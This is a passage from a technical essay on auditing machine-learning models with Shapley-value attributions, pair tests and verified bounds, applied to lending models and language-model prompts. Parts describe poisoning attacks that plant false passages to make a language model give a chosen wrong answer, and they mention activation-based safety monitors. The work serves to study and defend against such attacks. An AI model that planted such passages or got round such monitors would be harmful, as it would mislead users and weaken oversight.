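They also recoded race. The survey data distinguish eight racial categories, but the study's baseline encoding used four: White, Black, Asian and Other. Replacing these with two categories, any one of the four and everyone else, lowered the average score for race. When the two categories were White and everyone else, the average fell only slightly, but the share of people for whom race was the top feature fell sharply.

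Each encoding came with a newly trained model, so these results combine the effect of the encoding on the scores with the effect of changing the model. A model that receives only broad age bands has less information about age, so a lower score may correctly reflect lower reliance. Retraining alone can also change the ranking of features, and the comparison did not include models retrained on unchanged columns as a control.

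In another example, Hwang and colleagues kept the model fixed but grouped ages into 12 equally wide bands and replaced each exact age with its band's median before computing the scores. For one person, age fell from first place to fifth. In the insurance data, banding made age's score negligible for a 22-year-old, because 22 is an unusually low age but its band is not unusual. These two people were selected, so they don't show how common such changes are. The new scores also describe a different function, which rounds the applicant's age before running the model. An auditor who receives banded data for a model that reads exact ages is therefore explaining the wrong function.

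### Scoring groups of columns

The simplest remedy is to add the scores of related columns, as Hwang and colleagues did for the one-hot columns of race. This works in the linear example, since −8, −7 and −5 sum to −20, but it can fail when features interact.

Suppose a lender approves applicants who have both a steady income and low debt. One version of its system receives "steady income" as a single yes-or-no column. Another receives two columns, "high salary" and "permanent job", and counts income as steady only if both are true. Both versions output 1 for an applicant who meets every condition. For simplicity, let the background data be a single applicant who meets none of them and gets 0.

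The output changes only when the last condition is met, so the last column revealed gets all the credit. With two columns, each is last in half of the orders and scores ½. Splitting income into two columns makes three in all, and each scores ⅓, so income's total rises from ½ to ⅔.

Treating the group as one player, as Miroshnikov and colleagues do, avoids this. Income and debt then get ½ each, however many columns income has. Owen values also give a score to each column within a group. They average only over orders in which a group's columns arrive consecutively. Four of the six orders in the example qualify. Debt comes last in two of them, and each income column in one.

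| Method | High salary | Permanent job | Income in total | Low debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One income column | | | ½ | ½ |
| Two columns, scores summed | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅔ | ⅓ |
| Two columns as one player | | | ½ | ½ |
| Owen values | ¼ | ¼ | ½ | ½ |

Grouping also reduces the computation. With 30 columns in six groups of five, scoring the groups requires evaluating 64 sets, and Owen values require about two thousand for each group. Ordinary Shapley values require more than a billion. The exact formula for symmetric trees in *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* also extends to Owen values.

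But someone has to choose the groups, and that choice can determine the ranking. In the first table, debt ranks first if the second lender groups nothing, and income ranks first if it groups all three income columns. If it groups only bonus and rental income, as "irregular income", that group ranks first with −12. All three choices seem defensible. Larger groups also tend to rank higher because they combine the scores of more columns. A group called "finances" would rank first in most refusals, but the applicant would learn very little from it.

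Miroshnikov and colleagues group features by how much information they share, including through nonlinear relationships. They merge the most dependent features first, which produces a tree of possible groupings, from every feature alone to all of them together. The analyst then picks a threshold at which to cut the tree. Other researchers group features by meaning, which is easier to explain to an applicant but may leave strongly dependent features in different groups. An auditor who doesn't want the vendor to influence the ranking should fix the groups before seeing any scores.

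Auditors can remove the effect of encoding by treating it as part of the model. They mix entries from completed application forms, encode each mixed form the way the lender does, and run the model on the result. Two systems that return the same output for every possible form then get the same interventional scores, whatever bands or one-hot columns they use.

Scoring the form's entries also avoids two problems with derived columns, such as the ratio of debt to income. The ratio belongs with both income and debt, so it has no natural place when columns are divided into separate groups. Hybrids made from encoded columns can also contain a ratio that doesn't match the income and debt. A nonzero score for the ratio then proves that the model uses that column, but not that any change to the form would change the output. However, a form that asks for three kinds of income still has three income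 entries.

### Removing words from a prompt

A language model has no fixed list of features, so an analyst can attribute its answer to the prompt's tokens (words or parts of words), words, sentences or passages. The score of a sentence is generally not the sum of the scores of its words.

The Shapley formula requires a number for each shortened prompt, but a language model returns text. *TokenSHAP* (2024) uses the similarity between the model's answers to the shortened and full prompts as that number. This is a rough measure, since "the applicant qualifies" and "the applicant doesn't qualify" are similar in wording but opposite in meaning. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the probability that the model would give its original answer to the shortened prompt. This avoids comparing texts but requires access to the model's probabilities.

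There is no average word to fill a gap in text, so most tools delete the removed words or hide them from the model. Most deletions leave fragments, but deleting "not" from "the applicant did not default" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning. A Shapley score averages the effect of adding a word over random orders of all the words. The word is equally likely to be added at any position, so about half of its score comes from prompts in which most of the other words are missing. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires that the model's training included the kind of altered text used to compute the scores, a condition it calls validity. For a model trained on ordinary prose, few prompts with half their words missing would meet this condition. Removing whole passages is less disruptive because the remaining text is still readable.

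Language models usually sample each token from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) show in *llmSHAP* that this randomness breaks completeness. The value of each intermediate set appears in the sum with both a plus and a minus sign, and the two cancel only if they come from the same run. Storing one answer for each set and reusing it restores completeness.

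Even with stored answers, a nonzero score still does not prove that the model uses a word. The prompts with and without an ignored word have separate stored answers, which can differ by chance. Naudot and colleagues prove the null-player property only for words whose addition never changes the recorded values, a condition that even an ignored word is unlikely to meet when the output is random. Using exact probabilities as the value avoids this problem.

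Each subset of a prompt's parts needs its own model run, so an exact calculation with twenty parts takes more than a million runs. Sampling 100 random orders of 200 passages still takes about 20,000 runs. Wang and colleagues reduce the number of runs by searching in stages. To find the five most important of 200 passages, their method starts with ten groups of twenty, scores the groups, keeps the five with the highest scores and splits each in half. It repeats this until each group contains one passage.

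### Repeated passages

Passages often repeat one another, especially when a search engine has collected them to answer a single question. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), which computes Shapley values for such documents, acknowledges that its assumption of independent documents is unrealistic. If any one of three passages is enough to produce the answer, each gets a third of the credit, and a passage with a smaller but unique contribution can rank above all three. Deleting one passage at a time does worse, because no single deletion changes the answer and all three score zero.

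Wang and colleagues respond by averaging only the largest changes that a passage causes, for example the top fifth. Each of the three passages then scores 1. But the scores no longer add up to the total effect, and an irrelevant passage also scores higher because only its largest chance effects are averaged. The method is better suited to finding passages to investigate than to proving that the model used them.

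### Tests against known reliance

Testing prompt attributions properly requires knowing which part of the prompt determined the answer. In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) built such prompts from worked examples. Most of the examples fitted two rules, such as "add two letters" and "double the number of letters", and only one example showed which rule was right. They tested six models on 360 questions per task and kept only the cases the model answered correctly. Erasing one example at a time generally identified the decisive example best. This is unsurprising, because the question has no clear answer without that example. No method worked reliably across tasks and models. Their main comparison included Integrated Gradients but not Shapley values.

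Wang and colleagues tested Shapley-based scores on planted text, using six datasets and six models. In one experiment, an attacker had inserted false passages to make the model give a chosen wrong answer, so the experimenters knew which passages to look for. TracLLM, a method that modifies Shapley values and combines them with other scores, found 89% of them. That is useful for investigating an attack, but the method missed about one in nine, and the result is not for Shapley values alone.

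Many studies use weaker standards. *MaxShapley* (2025) compares its scores with full Shapley values and with the sources that human readers marked as relevant. A model may answer from what it learned in training without using those sources, so agreement with readers doesn't show that the model relied on them. Naudot and colleagues also used full Shapley values as the standard when they tested faster methods on GPT-4.1 mini with lists of four to ten symptoms.

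Other evaluations delete text and measure how the output changes. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) runs the model once with only the top-ranked sentences and once without them, then measures how much better the first run preserves the original output. This tests whether the sentences affect the model's output, but it favours attribution methods that also work by deletion.

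*Noiser* (2025) compared attribution methods on six small language models. On one task, SHAP had an average faithfulness score of 1.95, against 3.01 for hiding one word at a time and 5.07 for the paper's own method. Several methods have identical scores for two Gemma models, which suggests an error in the table. Without those two models, SHAP still scores lower than hiding one word at a time, with an average of 1.87 against 2.79.

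Shapley scores do little better on units inside the model. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scored 116 internal features of a language model, then altered each one directly and measured the effect. In the linear version of the test, the scores had a correlation of 0.26 with the size of the effect and −0.05 with its direction. The linear model's weights had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction. The scores may have predicted direction poorly because, as described earlier, the sign of a score in a linear model depends on whether the input is above or below average.

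*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritizes present-day safety work, including monitors that inspect a model's internal activations directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a related tool that translates these activations into text. Anthropic used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, although the tool's training does not explicitly reward faithful explanations.

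## Bounds on the scores and direct tests of reliance

For a neural network, an auditor usually has only estimates of the Shapley values. KernelSHAP can give credit to a feature that the network ignores, and a single run does not show how large its error is. The auditor can instead prove bounds on the exact score, or test directly whether the network relies on a feature by changing it and checking whether the output changes.

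### Which scores are practical to compute exactly

Whether Shapley values can be computed efficiently depends on both the value function and the type of model. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* sorts combinations of the two by whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. "Hard" in the table means no such algorithm exists unless P = NP.

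| Model | Interventional scores | Conditional scores |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, single tree or sum of trees | Polynomial time | Polynomial time if the features are independent, but hard if a set of records supplies the probabilities |
| Trees that vote on a class | Hard, even if the features are independent | Hard, even if the features are independent |
| Neural network | Hard, even if the features are independent | Hard, even if the features are independent |

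A boosted model computes an applicant's points as a sum over trees, so the points belong in the first row, while the decision to approve or refuse belongs in the second. A lender can therefore quickly compute exact interventional scores for the points, but has no guarantee of being able to do so for the decision based on them.

The gap in the first row arises because the conditional rule has no equivalent of the leaf-by-leaf shortcut for interventional scores.

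These results describe the worst case. Many networks are simpler, and an algorithm that exploits this can still finish in a reasonable time.

### Provable bounds for neural networks

*Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that computes lower and upper bounds on a network's interventional score, then narrows the gap between them until it is as small as the user wants.

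The Shapley formula averages a feature's contributions, *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*), over all sets *S* of the other features. The algorithm puts these sets into groups instead of evaluating each one. A group contains every set that includes certain features and leaves out certain others, with the rest undecided. For each group *B*, a verifier (a program that proves limits on a network's output) finds a range from $\underline\Delta_B$ to $\overline\Delta_B$ that contains the feature's contribution for every set in the group. Then

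$$\sum_B \Lambda_B\,\underline\Delta_B\;\le\;\varphi_i\;\le\;\sum_B \Lambda_B\,\overline\Delta_B,\qquad \Lambda_B=\frac{1}{(s+1)\binom{s}{r}},$$

where *s* is the number of features that the group has decided on and *r* is the number of those that it includes. The weight $\Lambda_B$ is the sum of the ordinary Shapley weights of the sets in the group.

Suppose a network takes age, income and debt, and the auditor wants the score for age. The other two features form four sets. The Shapley formula gives weight ⅓ to the empty set, ⅙ to income alone, ⅙ to debt alone and ⅓ to both together. If the algorithm splits the sets by whether they include income, the two sets without income have a total weight of ⅓ + ⅙ = ½, and so do the two sets with it. The formula for $\Lambda_B$ gives the same result, with *s* = 1 and *r* equal to 0 or 1. With invented ranges, the calculation might run as follows:

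| Groups | Weights | Proven range of age's contribution | Range of age's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four sets together | 1 | 0 to 12 | 0 to 12 |
| Without income; with income | ½; ½ | 1 to 5; 7 to 11 | 4 to 8 |
| Neither; debt only; income only; both | ⅓; ⅙; ⅙; ⅓ | 2; 4; 8; 10 | 6 |

After the first split, the auditor knows that the score is at least 4, which proves that the network uses age. The algorithm next splits the groups that contribute most to the remaining gap and stops splitting a group once its two limits are equal. For a linear model this happens immediately, because a feature's contribution is the same for every set.

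Interval arithmetic is the simplest way to obtain the ranges. If a neuron computes 2*a* − *b* and both inputs lie between 0 and 1, its output lies between −1 and 2. The verifier uses each layer's ranges to compute the next layer's. To cover a whole group of sets at once, it represents each hybrid input by a row of switches, one per feature, where 1 selects the applicant's value and 0 selects the background value. The verifier fixes the switches that all sets in the group share and lets the others take any value from 0 to 1. The resulting range contains the output for every set in the group, though it may be wider than necessary.

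Interval arithmetic loses accuracy because it doesn't track how quantities are related. If *a* is between 0 and 1, it computes a range of −1 to 1 for *a* − *a*, although the true value is always 0. Boetius and colleagues therefore use bounds that are linear functions of the inputs, which introduce no error where the network is linear.

They tested the algorithm on small networks, with 100 background rows and ten records per dataset. The table gives the median time on one graphics processor, with a cut-off at 600 seconds:

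| Data | Features | Neurons in hidden layers | Score known to within 10% of the output | Exact score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 20 | 8 | 16 s | 20 s |
| Credit card default | 23 | 64, 64, 64 | 127 s | 133 s |
| Cars | 25 | 32, 32 | 81 s | 316 s |
| Breast tumours | 30 | 32, 32 | 49 s | not reached |
| Sonar readings | 60 | 32, 32 | 13 s | not reached |

The SHAP package's exact method, which evaluates every set, was faster on the German credit data, taking 9 seconds. But it ran out of memory on every dataset with more than 20 features.

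The number of features does not predict the running time well. On three other datasets, with 28, 56 and 58 features, the algorithm could not reach even the 10% margin. The size of the network also matters less than how complicated its behaviour is. On a dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms, Boetius and colleagues widened a single hidden layer from one neuron to 32,768, and the running time grew only in proportion to the number of parameters.

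With many features, a margin of 10% of the output either way is also too wide to determine the sign of most scores, let alone their order. If sixty features shared the output equally, for example, each would get less than 2% of it.

Exact scores also let researchers check the estimators people normally use. On the mushroom data, 100 repetitions of KernelSHAP with the largest sample that fitted in memory took 346 seconds, while the exact calculation took 25 seconds. A single repetition was faster than the exact calculation, but measuring how much the estimate varies requires repeated runs.

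Proving that a feature's score is zero does not prove that the model ignores the feature. In the earlier loan example, the term's interventional score was exactly zero for every real applicant, although the term separated one group of car buyers from another. A proof also cannot justify the choice of background data, on which any ranking depends. A lower limit above zero on a feature's score does prove that the network uses the feature, but an auditor can usually prove that with far less computation.

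### One pair of inputs proves use

Two inputs that differ only in age but get different outputs prove that a model uses age. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) calls two such inputs a responsive pair.

An auditor can choose a pair of inputs that fits the claim being tested. A nonzero interventional score may come from a pair that describes people who could not exist. If the auditor instead changes a real applicant's age from 45 to 50 and leaves their 15 years of employment unchanged, both versions are plausible. A change in the output then proves that the model uses age in the stricter sense, which counts only inputs that can occur.

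Random search often quickly finds two inputs that differ only in one feature and get different outputs. Yadav and colleagues trained decision trees on three public datasets and drew random inputs until changing one chosen feature changed the predicted class. Depending on the depth of the tree, this took between 160 and 299 queries on average on census data, with sex as the feature, and between 176 and 905 on credit card data. An auditor who can see the model's scores as well as its decisions will usually need fewer queries, because changing a feature often shifts the score by too little to reverse the decision.

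An auditor who has the model file can search more systematically. A tree's output can change only where the feature crosses one of the tree's thresholds, so it is enough to test one value in each interval the thresholds create. If an ensemble splits on age at 25, 40 and 60, testing four ages covers every output that changing a given applicant's age could produce.

### Proving that no pair exists

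An exclusion claim requires proof that no responsive pair exists. For some models this proof is surprisingly cheap.

Each leaf of a decision tree permits a range of values for each feature. To prove that a tree ignores age, the auditor compares every pair of leaves with different outputs. If their ranges overlap on every feature except age, some applicant could move from one leaf to the other by changing age alone, so a responsive pair exists. If no pair overlaps in this way, the tree ignores age, even if some of its splits test age. A tree with 1,000 leaves requires about half a million comparisons, which takes a computer very little time.

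This check shows that the output of the tree that tested an applicant's district before their savings does not depend on district, although path-dependent TreeSHAP gave district a score of −0.2. Every leaf with output 0 requires low savings and every leaf with output 1 requires high savings, so no two leaves with different outputs overlap on savings. In the modified model, which favoured the north, the two low-savings leaves have the same savings range but outputs of 0.2 and −0.2, so the check detects the dependence on district even though the path-dependent scores were zero.

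In an ensemble, effects can cancel between trees. Suppose one tree adds 10 points for applicants over 60, a second subtracts 10 from applicants over 60 with low debt, and a third subtracts 10 from applicants over 60 with high debt. All three trees test age, but their sum ignores it. To detect this, let *A* be 1 for applicants over 60 and 0 for others, and let *D* be 1 for high debt and 0 for low. The sum is

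$$10A-10A(1-D)-10AD=0.$$

The same expansion works for any sum of trees. The auditor writes each leaf as a product of yes-or-no threshold variables, multiplies out the products and adds up the coefficients of identical terms. If applicants could have any combination of feature values, age has no effect on the model's output if and only if every term containing an age variable has a coefficient of zero. A leaf at depth six expands into at most 64 terms, so 500 trees with 64 leaves each give at most about two million terms. The arithmetic has to be exact, since rounding could turn a zero into a tiny number.

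Proving that age never affects the *decision* is harder. If applicants need a certain number of points to pass, age may change the sum over trees without ever moving an applicant across the pass mark. Deciding whether age ever affects the decision is, in the worst case, as hard as any problem in the class NP. Small trees can represent the clauses of a logical formula, each adding one point if its clause is true, with the pass mark set so that age matters only if all the clauses are true. Deciding whether age ever matters then requires deciding whether the formula has a solution. Constraint solvers can handle many such problems, but they are not guaranteed to finish on a given ensemble.

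For a neural network, the auditor can join two copies of the model that share every input except age, and add a final step that subtracts one output from the other. The auditor then uses a verifier to try to prove that the difference stays within a chosen limit for all permitted inputs. If the verifier cannot decide this for all of them at once, it divides the input region into smaller ones and tries again. It either completes the proof or finds a responsive pair, meaning two inputs whose outputs differ by more than the limit.

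The limit usually has to be above zero. Training tends to leave at least a small weight on every input, so few networks ignore a feature completely. A realistic claim is that changing age never moves the score by more than half a point, or never reverses a decision.

The verifier must also account for the fact that the copies share their other inputs. If it only bounds each copy's output between 0 and 100, the tightest range it can give for the difference is −100 to 100, even for a network that ignores age.

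Verifying a neural network is NP-hard in general. Experiments by Boetius and colleagues give a rough idea of the sizes current tools can handle. They used a network with three layers of 64 neurons for credit card data, and one with about 790,000 parameters for the much simpler mushroom data. Large language models, with billions of parameters, are far beyond these sizes. An exclusion claim is also harder to verify, because the proof has to cover every permitted applicant, whereas their verifier had to cover only mixtures of one applicant with the background data.

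A lender that wants to be able to prove it has excluded age from a model's inputs can replace each applicant's age with a fixed value before running the model. Age then cannot affect the output through that input, however large the network is, and an auditor has to check only a line or two of code.

### What random tests can establish

An auditor who can only send queries to a model cannot test every input, but repeated tests can limit how often the feature matters. Suppose that changing age alters the output in a fraction *p* of random tests. The chance of seeing no change in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives

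$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If 3,000 tests produce no change, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that age matters in fewer than 0.1% of such tests. This bound has the form that certification requires, holds for any type of model, and needs no explanation from the provider.

The bound applies only to the population from which the auditor drew the applicants and to the way the auditor chose the new ages. If every test changed the age by one year, the result provides little evidence about changes of thirty years.

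Random tests can also miss rare triggers. Suppose a model penalises older applicants only if they work for one particular employer, so that age matters in one test out of 10,000. Then 3,000 tests will miss the penalty 74% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding it requires about 30,000 tests. A vendor who hides a rule on purpose can choose an even rarer trigger, which would take more tests to find.

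Tests of this kind can also support ranking claims, but the auditor still has to choose a scale by deciding which change in the model's output matters. In the two-feature lending example, replacing an applicant's income with a randomly chosen applicant's moves the score by 25 points on average, and replacing debt in the same way moves it by 15. By this measure the model relies more on income. But if the pass mark is 60, each replacement reverses the decision for 25% of applicants, so the features tie. If the pass mark is 40, replacing income reverses half of the decisions and replacing debt reverses none. These results are easier to interpret than Shapley values because each describes a specific change.

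### Queries when the model has limited steepness

An auditor who knows something about the model can get a much stronger guarantee than a statistical bound. Bilodeau and colleagues give a procedure for models with a known limit on steepness. It tests, without false positives, whether changing certain features near an applicant's values can raise the output by at least ε. The auditor draws *n* random inputs from the neighbourhood, changing only those features, and reports that the model is sensitive to them if any input raises the output.

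Suppose the output can change by at most *L* times the largest change in any one feature. If the output rises by ε at some point, it must then be above its starting level everywhere within a distance ε/*L* of that point. A random input therefore has a reasonable chance of landing in the raised area. For *k* features and a neighbourhood of width δ, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate the probability of detection as

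$$1-\left(1-\Big(\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^{k}\right)^{n}.$$

Their example has ten features, such as ten pixels where a watermark might appear, with *L* = 1, a neighbourhood of 5% and a rise of 1%. Each query then has a 0.4<sup>10</sup> chance of detecting the rise, or about 1 in 9,500. They report a detection rate above 90% with roughly 20,000 queries, but the formula gives 88% for that number, and reaching 90% takes about 22,000.

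The formula assumes that the raised area lies entirely inside the neighbourhood. If the output peaks in a corner, only 1/1,024 of that area is inside, and random sampling would need more than 22 million queries for the same detection rate. A regular grid with three evenly spaced values per feature avoids this problem. It has 3<sup>10</sup> = 59,049 points, and every point in the neighbourhood is close enough to one of them that the grid would detect a rise of 1%. For a single feature, three queries are enough.

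The same limit on steepness does not make the Shapley scores reliable, because the impossibility theorem still holds under it. The number of direct queries required grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no procedure that treats the model as a black box can avoid this. The auditor also has to know the limit on steepness, and tree ensembles have none because their outputs jump.

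### When explanations save queries

Explanations can reduce the number of queries an auditor needs, as long as the provider supplies them honestly. Yadav and colleagues study a setting where a provider keeps its model secret but answers each query with a decision and an explanation. The auditor knows the type of model and wants to find out whether it uses a given feature.

Counterfactual explanations of linear classifiers reduce the number of queries an auditor needs the most. A counterfactual explanation is the nearest input that would get a different decision. The shortest route to a linear classifier's boundary is perpendicular to it, so each feature changes in proportion to its weight. If a feature such as age does not change, its weight is zero. The auditor can therefore tell from a single query whether the classifier uses age. Without explanations, the auditor would have to learn the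 classifier from its decisions, which takes a number of queries roughly proportional to the number of features.

This works only if the explanation is the nearest input when any feature may change. Many lenders would prefer to suggest changes that applicants can make, such as paying off debt. A counterfactual that is not allowed to alter age will show no change in age, however the model uses age.

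Anchors, another kind of explanation, are ranges of values around an input within which the decision stays the same. In the worst case, a truthful provider can choose anchors that give an auditor of a linear classifier no useful information. Typical anchors did help in the experiments. On the census data, an auditor who used them needed fewer than half as many queries to estimate the classifier's weights equally well.

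For decision trees, the provider can return the path that an input follows from the top of the tree to its leaf. The auditor then alters the input to explore other branches until the feature appears on a path. At worst, the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of nodes, but the averages were much lower:

| Data and feature | Depth of tree | Nodes | Queries with paths | Queries with random testing |
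|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, sex | 9 | 188 | 11 | 248 |
| Census income, sex | 15 | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Credit card default, sex | 9 | 234 | 17 | 176 |
| Credit card default, sex | 15 | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |

The comparison is biased toward the path method, which stops once it finds a test of the feature, whereas random testing continues until a decision changes. The path method would wrongly report that the savings tree uses district. An auditor should confirm what a path suggests by moving the feature across the threshold and checking whether the output changes.

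*XAudit* does not analyse Shapley scores, but for a linear model one exact interventional score would usually do the same work as a counterfactual.

### Checking explanations from a provider who may lie

If the provider may be dishonest, the auditor also has to check the explanations, which can take more queries than testing the model directly. Yadav and colleagues consider an anchor whose provider claims that a certain share of the inputs it covers get the same decision. By their bound, checking that share to within one percentage point at 95% confidence takes about 18,400 queries. With the same confidence, about 300 random pair tests will find a feature that matters in 1% of tests. They therefore recommend not using anchors when the provider is likely to lie. If the provider answers every query with a model other than the one it really uses, no number of queries will reveal the substitution,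 and a trusted third party has to hold the real model.

Applicants who compare their refusal letters are in a weaker position than an auditor who can choose the queries. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, study whether such a group could estimate how many of their explanations are wrong. Each person has a record, a decision and a local explanation, made up of a simple rule and a region around the record where the rule is supposed to match the model.

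To check one person's explanation, the group needs records from other people in the same region. If the smallest region contains a fraction λ of the population, the number of records required grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that no method can do much better in the worst case, and that one method needs only about this many records.

When data have many features, the regions can be extremely small. In one of their examples, the data lie on three concentric spheres, and the model gives the middle sphere a different class from the other two. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear rule that applies in a ball around the point either is wrong for at least a sixth of the data in the ball or covers at most a fraction 3<sup>1−*d*</sup> of the population, where *d* is the number of features. With 20 features, this fraction is less than one in a billion.

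Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's definition covers methods such as LIME, gradients and anchors. It excludes Shapley values because they come with neither a region nor a simple rule, so the theorem does not show that Shapley values are hard to check. An auditor who has the background data and can query the model on any input can recompute interventional scores if there are few enough features. A group of applicants with only their own letters cannot recompute them, because the calculation requires the model's outputs for hybrid inputs that nobody submitted. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that such groups can never guarantee that an explanation is trustworthy, and that a third party with greater access to the model must check it.

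### Finding reliance that experimenters planted

The most direct way to assess attributions is to build a model that relies on something known and check whether the attributions reveal it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a slight background blur to the training images of one class, so that a network could learn this signal instead of the task.

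The experimenters used a version of the pair test to confirm that a network had learned the signal. They added the signal to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the planted class. They classified networks whose predictions switched more than 85% of the time as reliant, and used those whose predictions switched less than 10% of the time for every signal as normal controls. This direct test gave them the correct answers against which they judged the explanations.

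The experimenters tested four gradient-based attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients but not SHAP. When the experimenters knew what to look for, the methods revealed the tag and the stripes but were less effective for the blur. The methods also raised false alarms: they could mark a signal in an image as important even when the network did not rely on it.

For unknown signals, Adebayo and colleagues compared the attributions of reliant and normal networks on images without the signal. The differences did not conclusively identify the reliant networks. This is a hard test, because an attribution can hardly highlight a tag that is not in the image. An auditor who looked through the training data would see tagged images, and might notice that they all belonged to one class.

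They also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants looked at a dog classifier's predictions, with or without explanations, and rated how likely they were to recommend it for use. Only one of the two groups received a warning about possible spurious signals. No type of explanation helped the unwarned group detect the classifier's reliance on such signals. In the warned group, only a method that tests for a concept named in advance was effective, and only for visible signals. The attribution method in the study, SmoothGrad, did not help either group.

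*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful. Its subtitle says that some explanations "may be effective" for detecting unknown spurious correlations, and the paper proposes a measure for comparing all types of explanation on this task. Adebayo and colleagues cite a similar experiment on text by Bastings and others, who found that an attribution method's success depended on the task and the planted signal.

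The more recent results on language models, described earlier, are also mixed. In 2025, TracLLM succeeded at finding planted passages, a task that suits attributions well because the passages are separate pieces of readable text and an investigator already knows that an answer is wrong. SHAP scores did much worse in the 2026 study of a model's internal features. The experimenters had not planted those features, but they measured their effects directly.

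Direct tests on images, like attributions, require somebody to think of the signal first. A hospital tag is a pattern across many pixels, so it isn't in the list of input variables, and an auditor has to suspect that tags matter before testing the model by adding or removing them. A lender's model has a list of columns, so an auditor can test all of them. With 30 columns, if about 6,400 pair tests per column produce no change, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence for the whole list that no column matters in more than 0.1% of tests.
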